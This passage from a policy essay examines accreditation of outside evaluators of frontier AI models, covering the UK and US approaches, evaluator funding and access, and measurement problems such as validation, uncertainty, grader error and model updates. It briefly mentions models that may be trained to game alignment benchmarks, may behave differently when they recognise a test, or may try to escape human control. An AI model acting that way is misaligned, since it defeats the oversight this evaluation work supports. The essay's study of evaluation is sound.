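Supplying methods is easier to combine with either of the other jobs. NIST, for example, has long both maintained measurement standards and run NVLAP. Still, a licensing office might insist on its own institute's methods and shut out better ones. Shared methods can also leave control with a few institutes. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes that led international joint tests also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed tasks and language expertise but had no documented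 role in running them. In the United States, CAISI could reasonably test models and publish methods while NVLAP, or a new body outside NIST, approved private testers.

### The case for accreditation, and the case for waiting

Supporters of accreditation point out that a hospital or regulator that receives an evaluation of a frontier model usually can't tell whether the evaluator did it well, since judging an evaluation takes the same expertise as doing one. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and says the quality of their services is unclear. It cites an estimate that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

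If buyers can't recognise quality, evaluators may compete on leniency instead. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A developer that can choose among self-appointed evaluators is in much the same position. Accreditation would at least set a minimum standard, and an evaluator that fell below it could lose its accreditation.

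Critics of early accreditation doubt that anyone knows what the minimum should be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a valuable role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

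Industry makes a similar argument. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. But financial auditors work from accounting rules that took decades to develop, which weakens the comparison.

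Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. If these people write the accreditation criteria, they may require applicants to share their assumptions about AI risk. Evaluators could also reduce their work to checklists, which are cheaper to sell and easier for an assessor to inspect. Accreditation would then reward evaluators for keeping good records, even if their tests were poor.

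Both sides have an interest in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, and Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the same field. Developers save money and trouble if the requirements come later. Cotra's objection is harder to discount because she wants more outside scrutiny and asks for the evidence to be public in the meantime.

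### The UK's choice, and approval in stages

In 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared accrediting assurance firms, certifying particular assurance processes, and certifying or registering individual professionals. It preferred to start with the professionals, and judged the market "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from accrediting firms or certifying processes.

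DSIT objected to accrediting firms on the grounds that their services vary too much for one general set of requirements, and that few suitable technical standards exist. It objected to certifying processes because this could be slow and expensive, and might imply a consensus that does not exist. Security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer products, took an average of six months to a year. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so a frontier evaluator's method could be out of date by the time it was certified.

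Even the preferred option needed preparation, because DSIT thought it might be premature to create a regulated profession immediately. It planned a consortium to work out what skills evaluators need. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, now leads on professional standards, and the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement.

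Certifying individuals is useful but does not cover the firms that employ them. A manager can still soften a well-qualified evaluator's report to keep a client. DSIT was also considering the whole assurance market, from recruitment software to medical devices. That variety makes general requirements difficult, but it is much less of a problem if an approving body looks at one kind of work at a time.

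Kalkar and colleagues propose approval of this kind. At first, the approving body would examine only what it can check now, namely technical expertise, knowledge of the field of use and documented quality management. As researchers validate methods, the body would also require their use. Each approval would cover a defined category of work, so an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess hacking ability. Laboratory accreditation and Singapore's programme for testers of AI applications already limit scope in this way.

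This addresses much of the case for waiting. An approving body could begin with tests that have clear outcomes, such as whether a model can break into a specified computer system, and leave out judgements about whether a developer's whole safety argument holds. Starting this way would not fully address the concerns of Cotra, who is most worried about those judgements. A narrow approval might also mislead the public, since a headline that a "licensed" evaluator has examined a model is unlikely to mention the scope of the licence. Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement of each evaluation's boundaries and limitations, which should help those who read it.

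### Access and payment

Accreditation places duties on the evaluator, but the developer controls access to the model. An accredited evaluator given only a chat window could write an accurate report, but it would cover very little, just as a water laboratory can test only the sample the utility provides. Accreditation would not give the evaluator the right to see the training records, interview staff or publish the results.

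Accredited evaluators would still depend on their clients for money, because the standard requires impartiality but not independence. Kalkar and colleagues note that government designation did not stop credit-rating agencies from giving risky securities top ratings. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result of an assessment but lets the assessed company pay the evaluator at market rates. An evaluator whose fee is the same whatever it finds still has reason to please the client in order to win another contract.

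An evaluator can depend on a developer's resources even when the developer pays it no fee. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running models, which OpenAI provided free. Adan and colleagues class such credits as giving only partial control over an evaluation's resources, because the provider may be able to withdraw them.

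Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues propose different remedies.

| Problem | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Deep, secure access in proportion to the level of assurance sought | The evaluator sets out what it needs, and an arbitrator can issue a binding decision |
| Choice of evaluator | Standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor | A fund administrator assigns the evaluator |
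| Payment | Disclosure of financial ties and urgent work on alternatives to payment by the client | Compulsory company fees go into a pooled fund |
| Oversight | Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" | An approving body that reviews completed work and can withdraw approval |

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Readers could learn from the level how much the evaluator saw, which an accreditation certificate does not show. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could inspect sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality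 agreement. Auditors would also have to wait before taking jobs with developers, as would developers' staff before taking jobs with auditors, a stronger rule than the one California enacted.

Kalkar and colleagues rely more on compulsion. Before starting, the evaluator would write a plan listing the information it needs, and the approving body would check that the requests were proportionate. A developer could object and offer an alternative, but the arbitrator would make the final decision. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not obtain a pass by withholding information. The fund administrator would pay for completed stages of work and would not pay more for finding more failures. Developers could challenge the choice of evaluator over a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but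 could not choose a replacement.

Developers and evaluators could adopt much of the first approach by contract, as the improvement in METR's terms between October and November suggests, but a developer can decline to renew a contract. The second approach deals with this directly and is the better answer to competition on leniency, though it needs legislation and several new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues model the pooled fund partly on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but this precedent is weaker than it looks. The board collects compulsory fees from companies to fund its oversight of auditors, and the companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match, because it can order an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay.

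## Can tests of fast-changing AI models meet the standard's technical requirements?

AI testers can already meet some of the requirements. A laboratory can train its staff, control its software, and log every prompt, setting and answer so that someone else can repeat the test. Showing what the results mean is harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

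| Requirement | Can AI testing meet it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Competent staff, controlled software, full records | Now | Cost |
| Method validation | Now for narrow tasks, not yet for most dangerous abilities | Little evidence that scores predict real harm |
| Measurement uncertainty | With adaptation | The usual margin covers only the choice of prompts |
| Metrological traceability | With adaptation | No physical unit, and errors in answer keys |
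| Interlaboratory comparison | With adaptation for simple benchmarks, not yet for agents | Small differences in set-up change the score |
| Identifying the item tested | Now for a fixed copy, with adaptation for an online service | The developer can change the service after the test |

### Validation

A laboratory can run a test correctly and still not measure what its customer cares about. Suppose it gives a model a published test of 500 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the model answers 92 per cent correctly. The staff are competent, the records are complete, and a second run gives the same score. But the customer wants to know whether the model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, which depends on skills that exam questions barely test, such as rescuing a reaction that has gone wrong. The laboratory only has to verify that it can run the published test properly if it reports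 the score as a measure of chemistry knowledge. Reporting the score as a measure of weapons risk takes the test outside its intended scope, so the laboratory must validate that use.

Crime laboratories faced this problem long before AI testers. Many were accredited and their examiners passed proficiency tests, but in 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that neither accreditation nor experience could substitute for evidence that a method works. It called for studies in which examiners compare samples whose origin the researchers know, so that the examiners' errors can be counted. Fingerprint comparison met this criterion, although with more false matches than many jurors would expect. Bite-mark comparison fell far short, even though courts had accepted it for decades.

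The closest equivalent for AI is a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others have only, say, an internet search. If models that score higher on the chemistry questions also give people more practical help, the questions have some value as a measure of risk. But these studies are slow, and researchers can't let volunteers make a real nerve agent, so they use harmless substitutes. Validation is much easier when the test directly measures the ability that worries the customer, such as breaking into a specified computer system.

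Low scores are harder to interpret, because the tester may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), addresses this in its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends experimenting with prompts and settings to find out what a model can do. It also recommends defining what is being measured, justifying the choice of tasks, and checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. A laboratory could base much of its validation evidence on this advice.

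However, the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing question sets. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which are among the most important tests for catastrophic risk. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents next.

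Formal standards are also at an early stage. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, established in November 2025, adapts existsoftware-testing standards to AI. ETRI, the South Korean research institute that led the work, says it covers tests of data and models, including tests for bias, resistance to hostile inputs and declining performance in use. But it only gives an overview of processes and types of test, so two laboratories could follow it, ask different questions and produce scores that can't be compared. A more specific standard on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) has a target date of December 2027, and another on benchmarks is in development.

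In January 2026, NIST issued draft voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary. In August, NIST released a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one fixed test (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Custom tests may suit customers better, but a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 would have to validate each one.

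### Uncertainty

A measurement without an uncertainty statement is incomplete, according to *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), and AI testers can certainly provide one. Suppose a customer sets a limit of 5 per cent harmful answers, and the laboratory finds 30 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. The failure rate is 3.0 per cent. If the prompts are independent, the approximate 95 per cent margin is

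2 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

The interval runs from 1.9 to 4.1 per cent, so the model passes even if the decision rule requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. If the laboratory instead finds 6 harmful answers to 200 prompts, the rate is still 3.0 per cent, but the margin is 2.4 points and the interval reaches 5.4 per cent. Under the same rule the laboratory cannot report a pass, although it hasn't shown that the model exceeds the limit either. (The approximation is rough with so few failures. An exact calculation gives 1.1 to 6.4 per cent and leads to the same decision.)

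These margins cover only the random variation from sampling the prompts. They leave out the effects of prompt wording, software settings and grading, any of which could change the decision.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts are really 100 requests in ten wordings each. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others, so extra wordings tell the laboratory less than new requests would. If the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth only

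1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182 independent prompts.

The margin grows to 2.5 points, and the model no longer passes.

Grading errors can have a similar effect. If an automatic grader missed a quarter of the harmful answers and raised no false alarms, the 30 it found imply a total of about 40. The estimate becomes 4.0 ± 1.4 per cent, which again crosses the limit. Real graders may well be this unreliable. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI graders with human annotators who judged whether agents had behaved safely. The graders disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. The humans also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

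A model's settings can also affect its score. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a set of hacking tasks by about 39 per cent, but they found no such effect on a second model. A laboratory could vary the settings and wordings and include the resulting spread in its uncertainty, much as a water laboratory includes losses during preparation.

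The laboratory also has to decide whether it is estimating a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction drawn by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). The margin of error is larger for the wider population, because the laboratory has seen only a sample of it. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, as NIST's *New Report* points out. Customers usually care about the wider population, because their users will ask questions that are not in the test.

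Testing a model only once on each task can also miss inconsistency. In the joint exercise, two models made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. Seah and colleagues found that one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 of the tasks, and the other did so in 45. Even a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get five tries in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time, if its errors fall at random. A company that wants help with drafting emails may be satisfied with the single-try score, while a hospital that wants drug doses checked needs to know how often the model gets every one of several tries right. The standard already requires the laboratory and the customer to settle such questions before testing starts.

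### References and comparisons

Harmfulness and hacking ability have no SI unit, so a laboratory testing AI models for these would have to use the other references that ISO/IEC 17025 accepts. It could link its results to a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, a published scoring procedure, and a reference model whose score other laboratories have established.

A benchmark's official answers have to be checked before it is used to test a model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score 84 per cent against the official answers.

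The reference model could be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. The laboratory would test it regularly, as a water laboratory tests a control solution. An unexpected change in the model's score would suggest that something in the laboratory had changed. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for the Quality Assurance of Laboratory Measurement Results* (2019) recommends checks of this kind, with charts to track the results.

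Published questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then score well from memory. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) tries to prevent this by testing volunteered models on data that it keeps from developers. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the programme opened in July with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks measures dangerous abilities. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also cautions that models may perform differently on new data and tasks.

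Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. Researchers discovered the faulty physics answers because they could read the questions, so whoever keeps a secret test needs independent experts to review it. A laboratory that tests an online service also has to send its secret questions to the developer's computers, so it would need an agreement that the developer won't keep them or train on them.

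Several laboratories have to test the same model to find out whether they get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises, and the first was the closest to a true interlaboratory comparison. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, in late 2024.

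| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, per cent correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes compared code and logs and found that their mathematics scores differed because they extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. In reading comprehension, the US institute had deliberately spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. Its score was more than 9 points above the UK institute's, a gap many times larger than either institute's stated margin.

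Organisers of proficiency tests often divide the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty, and investigate if the answer is above 1. For the mathematics scores from the UK and the US, this gives

(96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

if the margins are 95 per cent intervals, or about 1.0 if they are standard errors. On the first reading, the margins omit something that affected the results.

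The institutes also met every week and debugged their code together, which participants in a proficiency test may not do. Working together was a sensible way to improve the method, but it doesn't show that Singapore would have found its problem alone.

The later exercises were broader but less like comparisons. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In the third, described by Seah and colleagues, the institutes mostly divided the work. Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one model behaved safely in about 33 to 57 per cent of tasks and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks,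 so the sampling margin alone is up to 8 points.

For the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia agreed on a common set-up and then varied different settings. Some of the failures came from faults in the tests. One task gave the wrong file name, which spoiled 4 of 10 attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. A laboratory that counted all of these as a lack of ability could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

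Laboratories could already hold a proper proficiency test on a simple benchmark. Each would receive the same fixed model and written method, work alone, and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. Agent tests need more reliable environments and clearer rules for judging behaviour before they can be used this way.

### When the model changes

A laboratory's report applies to the item tested, but an AI developer can change the item a week later. The developer may alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question), add tools, or loosen safeguards. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, warned that further training could remove restrictions in place during the initial test. Even an unchanged model may behave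 differently when it recognises a test.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding list the version, components, permitted uses and operating environment, and that an update require reassessment. For an open-weight model, the laboratory can keep a copy and record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For an online service, the laboratory usually has to trust the developer about which version it tested. The developer could help by supplying a signed record of the configuration and keeping that version available for retesting.

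Cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data in phones and servers, offer a useful comparison. In a programme run by the US and Canadian governments, accredited laboratories test a named version of a module, and the certificate covers only that version. If the manufacturer repairs a fault, the new version may need revalidation, although small changes require less work than large ones. Manufacturers have at times waited more than a year for a certificate, leaving customers to choose between a validated version with a known fault and a repaired version without a certificate. Leading AI developers release models about every two months, so with a wait that long, most certificates would cover models that their developers had already replaced.

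Flexible scopes would remove one source of delay. An ordinary scope lists particular methods, whereas a flexible one describes a type of test and lets the laboratory add methods of that type without a new assessment. The accreditation body examines how the laboratory validates and approves new methods, and later checks examples. A laboratory could then replace a leaked question set within days. But flexible scopes rely on the laboratory's own validation, the requirement that AI testers find hardest to meet. They would work well for new sets of programming problems whose answers a computer can check, but badly for a new test of whether a model deceives its users.

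Retesting after changes is also practical if the contract defines what counts as a change. New weights could require the full set of tests, while a new tool might require only the tests it could affect. Short checks miss a lot, though laboratories will be tempted to use them for everything else. Suppose an update raises the true rate of harmful answers from 3 to 5 per cent. A laboratory that puts 200 fresh prompts to each version has less than a one in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For an 80 per cent chance, it needs about 1,500 prompts per version. Automated tests on that scale are affordable, but tests that need experts or volunteers are much harder to repeat for every release.

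ISO/IEC 42007 is still in development. JSA describes it as a framework and guidance for designing AI assessment schemes, which could combine product certification with management-system certification because AI systems keep changing. In such a scheme, a laboratory might test one version while an auditor checks whether the developer records changes, monitors problems and sends new versions for retesting when it should. The audit would address a weakness of one-off tests, since a laboratory can't know about an update that nobody reports. However, it would not measure the new version's failure rate, so the scheme would still need firm rules about when to retest. Because ISO/IEC 42007 is guidance for scheme designers, laboratories would still have to find valid tests elsewhere.
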